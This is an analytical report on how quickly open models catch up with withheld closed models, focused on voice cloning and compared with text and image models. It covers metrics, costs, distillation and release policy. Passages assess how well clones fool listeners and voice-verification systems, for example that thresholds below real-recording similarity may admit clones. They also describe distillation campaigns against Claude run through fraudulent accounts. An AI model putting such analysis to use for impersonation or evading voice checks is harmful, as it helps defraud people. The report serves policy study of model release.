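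Two programs score the synthetic speech. The first, a speech recognizer, transcribes it. The word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing or added words in the transcript, divided by the number of words in the original text. A WER of 2.25% means about one error in every 44 words. For Mandarin, testers count characters instead of words.

The other program recognizes speakers. It turns each recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice. Speaker similarity (SIM) is the cosine of the angle between the list for the synthetic speech, *a*, and the list for the reference recording, *b*:

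SIM = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

A SIM of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Researchers often multiply the score by 100, and the figures below are on that scale.

In English, Seed-TTS had a WER of 2.25% and a SIM of 76.2, compared with 2.14% and 73.0 for real recordings. Seed-TTS copies the speaker's style and surroundings from the reference recording, while a real person's can change from one recording to the next. A very high SIM therefore shows that a model has closely imitated one recording, not that it sounds more like the speaker than real recordings do.

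ByteDance published the list of test samples for Seed-TTS but not the model's weights, and it gave no reason for withholding them. It did warn that misuse could harm society, and it said its products watermark their output and check that a reference recording contains only an authorized user's voice. ByteDance may simply have wanted to sell the technology. EvalScope's *seed tts eval* page shows that a later version, seed-tts-2.0, is available through a hosted service. Seed-TTS is therefore a good example of a closed speech model, but it is less clear that it was withheld for safety, as Voicebox was.

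### Four months or two years?

The open model F5-TTS, from October 2024, has only about 0.3 billion parameters. Its English word error rate (WER) was 2.00%, lower than Seed-TTS's, so open models took about four months to match Seed-TTS at producing clear English speech. But F5-TTS matched speakers' voices less closely. Its English speaker similarity score (SIM) was 67.0, nine points below Seed-TTS's and six below that of the real recordings.

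dots.tts, from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is the first open model to pass Seed-TTS on average SIM in published comparisons. It scored 79.2 to Seed-TTS's 77.8 on that average, which covers English, Mandarin and an extra set of hard sentences full of repeated words and tongue twisters. Its developers released the weights in June 2026, about 24 months after ByteDance announced Seed-TTS. *dots.tts Technical Report* (Lian, Li et al., 2026) says the model was trained on 1.5 million hours of audio, 25 times as much as Microsoft used for VALL-E.

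Another Xiaohongshu team confirmed in August that open models had caught up. *FireRedTTS3* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reported an average SIM of 78.8 for the team's own open model.

| Speech | English WER | English SIM | Mandarin error rate | Mandarin SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 2.14% | 73.0 | 1.25% | 75.0 |
| Seed-TTS (closed, June 2024) | 2.25% | 76.2 | 1.12% | 79.6 |
| Seed-TTS, diffusion version (closed, June 2024) | 1.73% | 79.0 | 1.18% | 80.9 |
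| F5-TTS (open, October 2024) | 2.00% | 67.0 | 1.53% | 76.0 |
| dots.tts (open, June 2026) | 1.30% | 77.1 | 0.94% | 81.0 |
| FireRedTTS3 (open, August 2026) | 1.64% | 77.2 | 1.01% | 80.9 |

An open model may have matched Seed-TTS somewhat earlier. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 systems. Excluding models released later that summer, the closest open rival to dots.tts is VoxCPM 2, whose technical report also dates from June 2026. Its average SIM was 76.7, about a point below Seed-TTS. But Lian and colleagues mention three speech models from March and April 2026 without giving their scores. If any of them was open and matched Seed-TTS, the lag was 21 or 22 months.

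MegaTTS 3, also developed by ByteDance, is a harder case. It scored 77.1 for English SIM in a February 2025 paper, eight months after Seed-TTS, but its Mandarin SIM of 79.0 was slightly below Seed-TTS's. ByteDance published most of the weights but initially held back the encoder that people needed to clone a new voice.

In December 2025, 18 months after Seed-TTS, the open model GLM-TTS made fewer errors than Seed-TTS in Mandarin but still scored lower on speaker similarity (SIM). The *GLM-TTS Technical Report* (2025), from Z.ai and Tsinghua University, gives it a Mandarin SIM of 76.1, compared with 79.6 for Seed-TTS, and acknowledges that closed models led the Mandarin results.

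Open models passed the SIM score of real recordings much sooner in Mandarin than in English. In Mandarin, F5-TTS scored 76.0 in October 2024, against 75.0 for the recordings. In English, excluding MegaTTS 3, the first open models in these comparisons to pass the recordings' score of 73.0 were VoxCPM 2 and dots.tts in 2026.

The lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. ByteDance also tested a version of Seed-TTS that works entirely by diffusion, turning random noise into speech in several steps. Most later comparisons leave this version out, although it was better in English on both measures. F5-TTS did not match its WER of 1.73%, but Qwen3-TTS, an open model from Alibaba, reached 1.23% by January 2026, so that lag was at most about 19 months. By August 2026, after 26 months, none of the open models in these comparisons had matched the diffusion version's English SIM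 of 79.0. The best had 77.2.

Seed-TTS was unusually good at imitation, and other closed models had much shorter leads. MiniMax-Speech, which the Chinese company MiniMax announced in May 2025, had an English SIM of 69.2. An open model from 2024, MaskGCT, had already scored 71.4. MiniMax-Speech did lead in Mandarin similarity, with a SIM of 78.3, but VoxCPM 2 and dots.tts had passed it by June 2026, at most 13 months later.

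### How much does a similarity score show?

SIM can change even when the voice stays almost the same. ByteDance ran the real English recordings through the last component of Seed-TTS, which turns the model's internal representation into sound. The recordings' SIM fell from 73.0 to 70.2, although the speaker and the words were the same and the WER barely changed. A difference of two or three points between models could therefore come partly from sound processing.

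SIM can also miss differences that listeners hear. ByteDance fine-tuned Seed-TTS on one to ten hours of speech from each of five people, then compared it with the original model, which was given only 20 seconds of speech from each. SIM rose only from 77.9 to 78.9, but listeners clearly preferred the fine-tuned version, by 0.37 on a scale from −2 to +2. ByteDance noted that this version captured subtle changes in rhythm and pronunciation. The 1.4-point SIM gap between dots.tts and Seed-TTS is therefore weak evidence that people would find dots.tts the better imitator.

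Developers can also train a model to do well on the measure. Chen and colleagues rewarded JoyAI-Voice 2.0 for a low word error rate (WER) and high speaker similarity, the two qualities Seed-TTS-Eval scores. ByteDance tried this with a version of Seed-TTS and found that the model spoke more slowly and clearly, which lowered the WER but made the speech less natural. A model that removes someone's accent may have a lower WER but imitate that person less well.

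The dots.tts model did not use a reward of this kind, but its audio encoder was trained to match the internal features of WavLM, a speech model that is also the basis of the program that calculates SIM. This could have raised its SIM score without making its voices more convincing. FireRedTTS3 learned from a different speech model and did almost as well, so the shared use of WavLM probably doesn't explain the whole result.

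Shen and colleagues also retested an early version of dots.tts with the official scoring software. They found an average SIM of 78.7, almost the same as the 78.8 its developers reported. Its English WER was 1.80%, worse than the reported 1.34% but still better than Seed-TTS's. The retest is useful but not fully independent, since both teams have ties to Xiaohongshu.

The open lead in similarity extends beyond English and Mandarin. Shen and colleagues compared models on MiniMax's 24-language test. FireRedTTS3 had an average SIM of 84.8, compared with 76.6 for MiniMax's closed model and 65.5 for a model from the American voice company ElevenLabs. The error rates of FireRedTTS3 and MiniMax were nearly equal, at 3.75% and 3.77%. But MiniMax published its test in May 2025, and both MiniMax and ElevenLabs have newer products, so these scores don't show that open models were ahead of the best closed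 ones in August 2026.

The tests also provide little evidence of how models handle poor recordings, which may be all an impersonator has. Seed-TTS did badly when the reference recording contained music or a lot of noise. Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* how they trained Alibaba's model to handle phone lines, Bluetooth microphones, echoes and speakers wearing masks. If closed models are better with such recordings, their lead in cloning a voice from a bad voicemail could be longer than Seed-TTS-Eval suggests.

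### Which voices do listeners prefer?

Artificial Analysis' Speech Arena, like its image ranking, turns blind votes into Elo ratings. Listeners hear two clips of the same text and choose the one that sounds more natural. On June 22, 2026, the *Speech Arena Leaderboard* ranked Alibaba's closed Fun-Realtime-TTS first with 1,224 points. The best open model, Fish Audio S2 Pro, had 1,117.

If *D* is the difference between two ratings, the probability that a listener prefers the higher-rated model is:

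P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

The closed model led by 107 points here, which means listeners would prefer it about 65% of the time. Earlier that month, Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026) gave the closed model's rating a margin of error of 16 points either way, based on 962 appearances. That margin alone puts the lead between 91 and 123 points, and the preference between 63% and 67%. The open model's rating has its own margin of error, so the true range is somewhat wider.

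Expressing this gap in months requires knowing when a closed model first reached the open leader's level. The exact date is unclear, but it was no later than November 7, 2025, when Modular (2025), which supplied software for running Inworld's closed TTS 1 Max, announced that the model had reached first place. Several months later, Artificial Analysis still rated TTS 1 Max 44 points above Fish Audio S2 Pro, at 1,165 to 1,121. Between that ranking and the one from June 22, Fish Audio's rating moved by only 4 points and one Google model's by 18, so Inworld's lead had probably not disappeared. By June 22, open models had therefore trailed for at least 227 days, or more than seven months.

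Closed models have improved since. Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS led the ranking on July 16 with 1,237 points, though Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that its margin of error overlapped with the runner-up's. ElevenLabs launched Eleven v4 on September 28. In *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026), the company says about 75% of listeners preferred it to competing models in blind tests, which would correspond to a lead of about 190 points. By November 18, Eleven v4 ranked first with 1,341 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*.

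Subtracting Fish Audio's June rating from that figure would be misleading because the site recalculates its ratings several times a day, and developers have released new open models since June, including FireRedTTS3. The gap may have grown since then, but these ratings can't show by how much.

The arena also tests open and closed models with different kinds of voices. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* explains that closed models usually use their developers' stock voices. Most open models don't come with stock voices, so the site has them clone recordings of professional actors. Part of the closed models' lead may come from well-chosen voices.

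To deal with this, Artificial Analysis also runs a Controlled Voice Arena, in which every model clones the same recordings. For English, there are eight professional recordings. This comparison is fairer, but it is meant to measure qualities such as naturalness, pronunciation and pacing, not how closely a clone resembles the speaker. A model could therefore do well with a pleasant voice that doesn't sound like the speaker.

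Closed models also seem to lead in expressiveness. Lian and colleagues used EmergentTTS-Eval, a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compares each model's audio with audio from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts.

| Model | Overall win rate | Win rate for emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS (closed) | 70.7% | 95.9% |
| dots.tts, early version (open) | 49.2% | 72.7% |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 (closed) | 33.9% | 30.4% |
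| F5-TTS (open) | 15.3% | 26.8% |

The judge may favor Google's own speech models, and the closed models used stock voices while dots.tts cloned one from a short recording. But the table shows how much open models have improved since F5-TTS, and that closed models don't always do well. Emotion may matter a great deal for misuse, since someone pretending to be a relative in trouble has to sound frightened as well as familiar.

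### Can people tell a clone from a real voice?

In ByteDance's listening test, people heard a reference recording, then speech from Seed-TTS and the real speaker in random order. They rated which of the two was closer to the reference in voice and expression. On a scale from −2 to +2, Seed-TTS scored −0.07 in English and −0.08 in Mandarin, and ByteDance treats a gap smaller than 0.1 as no real difference. Earlier systems, including VALL-E and Voicebox, scored below −1. Microsoft and Meta had kept those two private, so ByteDance presumably tested its own versions. ByteDance was also judging its own product, and the listeners were not trying to spot a fake.

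*People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that people judged a clone and a recording of the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real, they correctly identified AI voices only about 60% of the time. *Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic* (Lavan and colleagues, 2025) found that clones could sound as real as human recordings, but that AI-generated voices that didn't imitate a particular person were less convincing.

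Barrington and colleagues made their clones with ElevenLabs' software. In the 24-language test, the ElevenLabs model had an English SIM of 61.3, the lowest of the six systems, while the open FireRedTTS3 had 86.8. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different speakers and perhaps different versions of the software, but it suggests that a clone can fool many people with a similarity score far below the record. Open models probably reached that level before they matched Seed-TTS, though a listening test of open clones would be better evidence.

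In some ways, fake voices are also easier to detect in the laboratory than on the phone. Participants know that some of the voices are fake, while someone who gets a call from what sounds like a distressed relative may not consider that possibility. A phone line can also hide small flaws. On the other hand, a caller using a cloned voice has to answer questions as the real person would, which no clip-based test measures. None of these results shows how often a victim would believe a clone, or whether a closed model would deceive more people than an open one.

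Attackers may not need zero-shot cloning if they have plenty of recordings. ByteDance compared Seed-TTS, using a 15-second clip, with older systems trained on about five hours of recordings of each speaker. Listeners tended to prefer Seed-TTS for ordinary voices but the older systems for people with strong accents or unusual styles. Someone who wants to imitate a politician can often find hours of speeches online. Withholding a zero-shot model mainly protects people with few public recordings, because an attacker may only be able to get a short clip of them.

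### Do the text and image lags hold for speech?

They hold for some measures. The table compares the speech lags with the nearest results for text and images. The Seed-TTS lags start at its announcement, and the listener-preference lag starts on the date when TTS 1 Max was known to be in first place.

| Measure | Lag for speech | Comparison with text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Clear English (WER) | About 4 months for Seed-TTS, at most 19 for its diffusion version | The shorter lag is similar to the 3–7 months in most 2026 estimates for text, and to the 4.5 months between DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion |
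| Resemblance to the speaker (average SIM) | About 24 months, perhaps 21 | Much longer than recent lags for text, but close to GPT-3's 23 months |
| Resemblance in English, diffusion version | At least 26 months | Longer than GPT-3's lag |
| Listener preference | At least 7 months by June 2026 | Similar to GPT Image 2, which open models had not matched after 7 months |
| Deceiving a listener | Unknown | Stable Diffusion was about as good as DALL·E 2 at passing for real after 4.5 months |

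The preference gap is also similar for speech and images. On Artificial Analysis, the best open speech model was 107 points behind in June 2026, and the best open image generator was 109 points behind by September. Voters judge different things in the two arenas, so the close match may be a coincidence.

The long lag in voice similarity rests mainly on one very good closed model, Seed-TTS. MiniMax-Speech, also closed, had no lead in English similarity. A developer therefore shouldn't expect every new voice cloner to stay scarce for 24 months, just as GPT-3's 23 months were a poor guide to later language models. Open models are also much better than in 2024, when F5-TTS was among the best, so a new closed model would have to be far better than Seed-TTS to gain a similar lead.

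Which lag matters depends on the kind of misuse. Automated spam calls can use any pleasant voice, so clarity and naturalness matter most, and open models probably trail by a matter of months. In scams that imitate a relative, whether the voice is good enough to fool people matters more than whether it equals the best result so far, and nobody has measured when open models became that good.

SIM is a more direct measure for attacks on voice identification, which Microsoft warned about with VALL-E, because such systems also compare voices by computer. Even so, an attacker may not need to match Seed-TTS. Real recordings of the same speaker scored only 73.0 on average in the English test, so a system must usually set its threshold lower than that to accept real customers. F5-TTS, which scored 67.0, might have passed some of these checks in 2024, unless the systems also tested for signs of synthetic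 speech.

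## Why are some models copied sooner than others?

An open copy of a closed model appears only when someone can build one and is willing to publish it. Computing power was the main barrier to matching GPT-3. For voice cloning, the barrier is more likely a shortage of private recordings. But several companies had matched GPT-3 long before anyone shared comparable weights, so much of the 23-month lag before an open copy appeared came from their decisions to keep their models closed.

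### Why an open GPT-3 took so long

In case studies for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier identified nine models comparable to GPT-3 that came before Meta's OPT-175B, none of which had widely available weights. Each developer changed something, such as the size, language or training method, rather than copying GPT-3 exactly, probably because a better or different model attracts more attention than a duplicate. For example, DeepMind's Gopher was larger, and Naver's HyperCLOVA was designed for Korean.

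Each developer of these models needed roughly $1 million to $10 million for computing. Cottier estimated that computing made up 87% of the combined cost of computing and salaries (90% confidence interval, 64% to 98%). Training text cost at most a tenth as much as computing, because everyone used similar material from the web.

Skilled people mattered more than their salaries suggest, because even a developer with enough money can't always hire them in time. Training a model across many chips takes different skills from designing it, and universities struggled to hire engineers with those skills. Only AI companies with teams of ten or more succeeded, with the possible exception of BLOOM's developers, who recruited many outside contributors and got €3 million of computing from French research agencies.

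Meta needed only a small part of the 23 months to build OPT-175B. The project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and Meta published the model about four months after finishing it. Meta therefore probably started around 17 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The work would have taken longer in 2020, when there were fewer tools and published details to work from. Even so, most of the lag seems to have been a wait for a company that wanted to copy GPT-3 and share the result.

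### The volunteers who tried

EleutherAI, a group of mostly software engineers and hobbyists, formed in July 2020 to build a public copy of GPT-3. According to the group's paper, *EleutherAI* (2022), members wanted outsiders to be able to study such a model so that its dangers would not stay hidden inside companies. One member, Connor Leahy, had tried to copy GPT-2 in 2019.

Google lent EleutherAI chips, but not enough to train a model of GPT-3's size. In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to provide more. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3* reports that CoreWeave wanted an open model that its customers could use, and that neither paid the other. Stella Biderman, a leading member of EleutherAI, told the others that they had the resources to train a GPT-3, according to the group's history of its first year.

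A chip shortage then delayed the hardware for months. In February 2022 the group published GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest public language model at the time, with about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. Sid Black, one of its main developers, told Cottier that they probably could have matched GPT-3 with more chips, and later put the chance that they had the necessary skills at 40% to 50%. Cottier thought this was overconfident, but gave them a better than 20% chance of succeeding by February 2022 with enough computing power from the start. Biderman's announcement, made before the delays, shows that the group believed in early 2021 that it had the means.

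### Papers, tools and people

A developer can keep its weights private and still make copying easier by publishing tools, datasets or papers. Cottier calls the result a diffusion cascade, in which each release fills a gap for the next group until somebody can build the whole model. Nvidia's Megatron-LM, free software for training very large language models, was among the most important releases. The developers of OPT-175B, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B all used it. EleutherAI's public dataset, the Pile, supplied the training data for GPT-NeoX-20B and some of the training data for OPT-175B.

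Smaller open models helped less in copying GPT-3, because a developer still had to train the full-sized version from scratch. They can save developers of speech models more work. For example, dots.tts started from a text model with 1.5 billion parameters that Alibaba had already published, which improved its rhythm and its pronunciation of written text.

Developers have become more secretive about their methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in detail but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's. They think new methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs.

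Secrecy hasn't prevented fast copying, though. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some of them with several times less computing power. Cloutier and colleagues see this as a cycle in which one company makes an advance, others work out how, and the gap closes until the next advance.

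### How an expensive ability becomes cheap

The cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls over time, as chips improve and developers find better algorithms and data. Pilz and colleagues express this with two functions. An investment *i* buys an amount of computing *f*ₕ(*i*), and that computing produces a model with performance *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

As both functions rise over time, a given performance needs a smaller investment, so more groups can afford it (the access effect). A given investment also produces a better model, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead (the performance effect). A withheld model can therefore become easy to copy without its developer's lead shrinking.

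For example, suppose a model costs $100 million to train, the upper figure that Pilz and colleagues give for GPT-4. Let *s* be the yearly improvement from software, *h* the yearly improvement from hardware and *B* the budget of a group that wants to match the model. The wait in years is:

*t* = log($100 million / *B*) / log(*s* × *h*)

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 for *s*, which means that reaching the same ability takes a tenth as much computing each year as it did the year before. The 80% interval runs from 2 to 50. Chip performance per dollar has doubled about every two years, so *h* is about 1.4.

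| Budget | Software improves 2× a year | 10× a year | 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 27 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| $1 million | 53 months | 21 months | 13 months |
| $100,000 | 80 months | 31 months | 19 months |

On the central estimate, a startup with $1 million could train a matching model in less than two years. But the estimate counts only the final training run. Epoch AI found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so the full cost of matching a model would be higher.

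The value of *s* is also disputed. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at only 1.6× a year when data and model size stay fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers about 3× from the falling price of running open models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking the least computing that any model has needed to reach a given test score. MIRI's approach is the most relevant to copying, because someone copying a model can use better data and a smaller design. But it probably overstates the rate, since some of those models may do better on tests than in real use.

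In older examples, costs fell more slowly than Epoch AI's best guess. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price. That is a fall of about 3.2× a year, including savings from better hardware.

Pilz and colleagues write that followers can catch up with the leader when performance reaches a ceiling, where further improvement is impossible or useless. By the early 2000s, software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, and after that a larger budget improved the results very little. A ceiling may also explain why open models matched Seed-TTS so quickly on clear English. Seed-TTS's word error rate was already close to that of real recordings, so ByteDance had little room to extend its lead.

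### How much does distillation help?

Distillation lets a follower skip some of the expensive work by training on a stronger model's outputs. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage several times smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

If distillation cuts the computing a follower needs by a factor of four, a tenfold computing disadvantage becomes 2.5-fold. If software improves 10× a year, the follower would then catch up in about five months instead of 12. That is close to the measured lag of open language models, but the match is only suggestive, because the factor of four is an assumption and estimates of software progress may already include some distillation.

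How well distillation works depends on the skill and on the size of the model being trained. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 94% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, and 62% on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 72%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. An attacker who wants one narrow skill may therefore be able to train a much smaller model than someone who wants a general substitute.

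Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a committee of Congress.

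Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks the effect is smaller and shrinking. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that developers mainly use a rival's outputs early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Most of the work comes afterwards, including much training by trial and error. The strongest model's outputs aren't always the best ones to train on, either. Lambert also thinks that Claude Fable 5 came out too late for its outputs to have been used in training Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

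The number of exchanges supports both sides to some extent. Lambert says datasets for this early stage have contained around a million prompts. Anthropic attributes 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, which would be plenty, but only 150,000 to DeepSeek. The figures show that companies tried hard to distill Claude, but they don't measure how much better the companies' models became. Anthropic also has an interest in the question, since it uses these findings to argue for restricting chip exports to China.

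The disagreement matters less for a withheld model, because outsiders can't distill a model without its outputs. That protection can disappear quickly once hosted access begins. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. While a model is withheld, developers can also learn from other models, including open ones. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Thinking Machines, an American company, used the open Kimi K2.5 in training its own model, Inkling.

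### Leaks, theft and the decision to publish

When a model leaks, as Stable Diffusion did, others can get it without paying to train it. Cottier found no leak or theft of a GPT-3-like model, though the victim of a theft might never notice it. Cottier expected theft attempts to become more likely as models grew more valuable. At some point, stealing a model may cost a skilled group less than training one.

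In most cases, however, the weights become public because a company decides to publish them. Lambert's *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) notes that the leading open language models used to come almost entirely from Meta and now come from China. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) finds that most Chinese AI developers publish their weights, and argues that this brings them more users, whose work then helps improve the models. By March 2026, people had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

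These policies can change quickly. Baidu had been committed to closed models, but it published a model openly after DeepSeek's success with R1. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open AI "the path forward" in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was preparing a closed model and promising open versions "eventually". Epoch AI also saw signs that Alibaba was becoming more closed. If a few Chinese companies stopped publishing, the lag for language models could grow by months even if no one's technical ability changed.

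### Text, images and speech compared

The resources needed to copy a model differ greatly between the three kinds.

| | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of open models | Kimi K3: 2.8 trillion parameters | Qwen Image 2.1: 7 billion; HunyuanImage 3.0: 80 billion | F5-TTS: 0.3 billion; dots.tts: 2 billion |
| Computing cost of training | GPT-3: at least $4.6 million; GPT-4: reportedly up to $100 million | Unclear, but probably less than for leading text models, which are much larger | dots.tts: perhaps $100,000 at GPT-3's prices |
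| Data | Web text, plus specialized data that costs the leading companies billions of dollars | DALL·E: 250 million captioned images; Stable Diffusion used a public collection | dots.tts: 1.5 million hours of audio, about 80% of it private |
| Published methods | Detailed for GPT-2, almost nothing for GPT-4 | Google described Imagen in a paper | Detailed for VALL-E, Voicebox and BASE TTS, but not for Voice Engine |

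(The size of Kimi K3 comes from scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*)

The figure for dots.tts is a rough estimate from the training details in *dots.tts Technical Report*. The main stage had 700,000 steps, each with about 8 hours of audio, and a final stage had 100,000 more. If the steps were the same size in both, the model processed about 6.4 million hours, counting repeats. The audio has 25 frames a second, and training a model takes around six operations per parameter for each frame. With 2 billion parameters, that gives:

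6 × (2 × 10⁹) × 25 × 3,600 × (6.4 × 10⁶) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ operations

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, more than 40 times as many. At the same price per operation, dots.tts would have cost a little over $100,000, about twice the estimate for OpenGPT-2. The true cost could easily be two or three times higher or lower. The estimate also leaves out experiments and the cost of training Alibaba's text model.

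Image generators were probably the easiest of the three kinds of model to copy in 2022, because they were small, Google had described its method, and anyone could download hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. GPT Image 2, however, plans a picture before drawing it. If that planning depends on a strong language model, image generators may now be harder to copy, for the same reasons as text models. This is a guess, but it would fit the longer lag.

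### Is private data the barrier in voice cloning?

Computing is unlikely to explain why open models took about two years to imitate speakers as closely as Seed-TTS. Thousands of companies could afford $100,000 of computing. Larger models also aren't consistently better at imitation. The dots.tts report lists English speaker similarity for ten systems of known size, and the correlation between size and similarity is only 0.17. MegaTTS 3, which has 0.5 billion parameters, scored the same as dots.tts, which has 2 billion, and ten points higher than FireRedTTS 2, which has 1.5 billion.

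Private recordings are a better explanation. The dots.tts developers had about 1.2 million hours of private Chinese and English speech, compared with roughly 300,000 hours from public collections. Open speech recognizers can write the transcripts, so the scarce part is the audio itself. ByteDance made Seed-TTS, and teams at Xiaohongshu built the two open models known to have passed it on average similarity. Both companies run large social media platforms, so they can probably collect speech more easily than a university can, although the dots.tts report doesn't say where its private recordings came from.

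Some evidence also goes against this explanation. Amazon's BASE TTS sounded barely more natural with 100,000 hours of training data than with 10,000, though Amazon measured naturalness rather than similarity. Methods also improved between 2024 and 2026. Many earlier systems turned speech into a fixed list of codes, which can lose details of a voice, while dots.tts uses continuous values. But VibeVoice also uses them, and its English similarity was only 68.9, so continuous values alone aren't enough for high similarity.

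A direct test would be to retrain dots.tts on only the public recordings and measure how far its similarity score falls. No one seems to have published such a test. Until then, the importance of private data is only inferred from the low cost of computing and the weak effect of size.

Part of the lag also came from a decision not to publish. If ByteDance had published all of MegaTTS 3 at once, including the part needed to clone a new voice, the lag on English similarity would have been only eight months.

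### Does announcing a withheld model shorten its lag?

Publicity probably speeds up copying when a model surprises people. Cottier ranked it as the most important factor that sped up the copying of GPT-3, ahead of free computing and open tools. Rivals learn from an announcement that an approach works, which makes it easier to justify spending millions on it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did.

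Demonstrations of GPT-3 seem to have attracted more attention than its paper. OpenAI wrote the paper in a deliberately subdued style and published it without its usual blog post. For the next six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their later peak. They rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when people with early access began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working code. EleutherAI formed that month.

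Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind said that GPT-3 gave the company an "organizational push", although work on Gopher's predecessors had already begun. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, found GPT-3 impressive but not surprising, and thought someone else would have reached the same scale eventually.

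The effect on the open lag is harder to estimate, since neither DeepMind nor Google published its weights. But Meta gave researchers access to OPT-175B, which it built specifically to replicate GPT-3. Without the announcement, Meta would have had nothing to replicate, and GPT-3's abilities might well have stayed scarce for longer than 23 months.

An announcement probably does less to speed up copying when rivals are already working on the same thing. By the time OpenAI announced Voice Engine in March 2024, people could already download several voice cloners, and OpenAI published few details that would have helped anyone build a better one. By contrast, Microsoft explained VALL-E's method when it announced the model. The first open code followed within two weeks, and its author could hardly have written it from the announcement alone.

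A developer can also delay the announcement, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 and DeepMind did with Gopher, but outsiders can't prepare for a model they don't know about. A developer that wants to warn people without helping rivals much could describe what its model can do but not how it works, though GPT-3's history suggests that a striking demonstration may be enough to start others copying.

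## Whom does withholding a model delay?

Withholding a model delays some people much longer than others, depending on what else they can get. A criminal group may be able to steal the weights or buy access through an intermediary, while a small company that wants the model for defense usually has to wait for a legal alternative. Under one set of assumptions, withholding delays casual misusers by far the most, and it delays such defenders slightly more than well-equipped attackers. Voice cloning doesn't fit that pattern well, because casual misusers can already clone a voice on several commercial websites.

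### How long each group waits

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can look for a substitute while a developer withholds its model. Opportunistic misusers act mainly when a tool is easy to get. Defenders are the many software maintainers, companies and public bodies that would use the model for protection.

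In Commey's calculation, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random time, at a yearly rate of λ_S for adversaries and λ_D for defenders. Each rate combines every route to a substitute, including theft, leaks, distillation and a rival's release. In the baseline case, λ_S is 0.95, so an adversary without a substitute has about a 0.26% chance of getting one on any given day and a 61% chance within a year. The average wait for adversaries is 1/λ_S, or just under 13 months. For defenders, λ_D is 0.70 and the average wait is about 17 months.

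Commey counts early access as worth more than late access, using a discount rate ρ of 0.35 a year. A day of access a year from now therefore counts for about 70% of a day of access today (e^−0.35). Someone who gets a substitute at time *T* and keeps it forever has this much discounted access:

∫ e^(−ρ*t*) d*t* from *T* to ∞ = e^(−ρ*T*) / ρ

Since *T* is random, the next step is to average over all its possible values. At a constant rate λ, the average of e^(−ρ*T*) is λ/(λ + ρ), which gives the discounted access *A*:

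*A* = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

If the developer withholds the model, adversaries get *A* = 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or 2.09 discounted years of access, and defenders get 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or 1.90. If the developer had published it at once, both would have had 1/ρ, or 2.86. Each group therefore loses 1/ρ − *A*, which equals 1/(λ + ρ). Adversaries lose 0.77 discounted years and defenders lose 0.95, so withholding slightly favors the adversaries.

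The group with the higher rate does better at any discount rate. But nobody has measured either group's rate, and Commey chose the baseline values only to illustrate the calculation. The calculation also keeps both rates constant, although copying a model usually gets cheaper over time.

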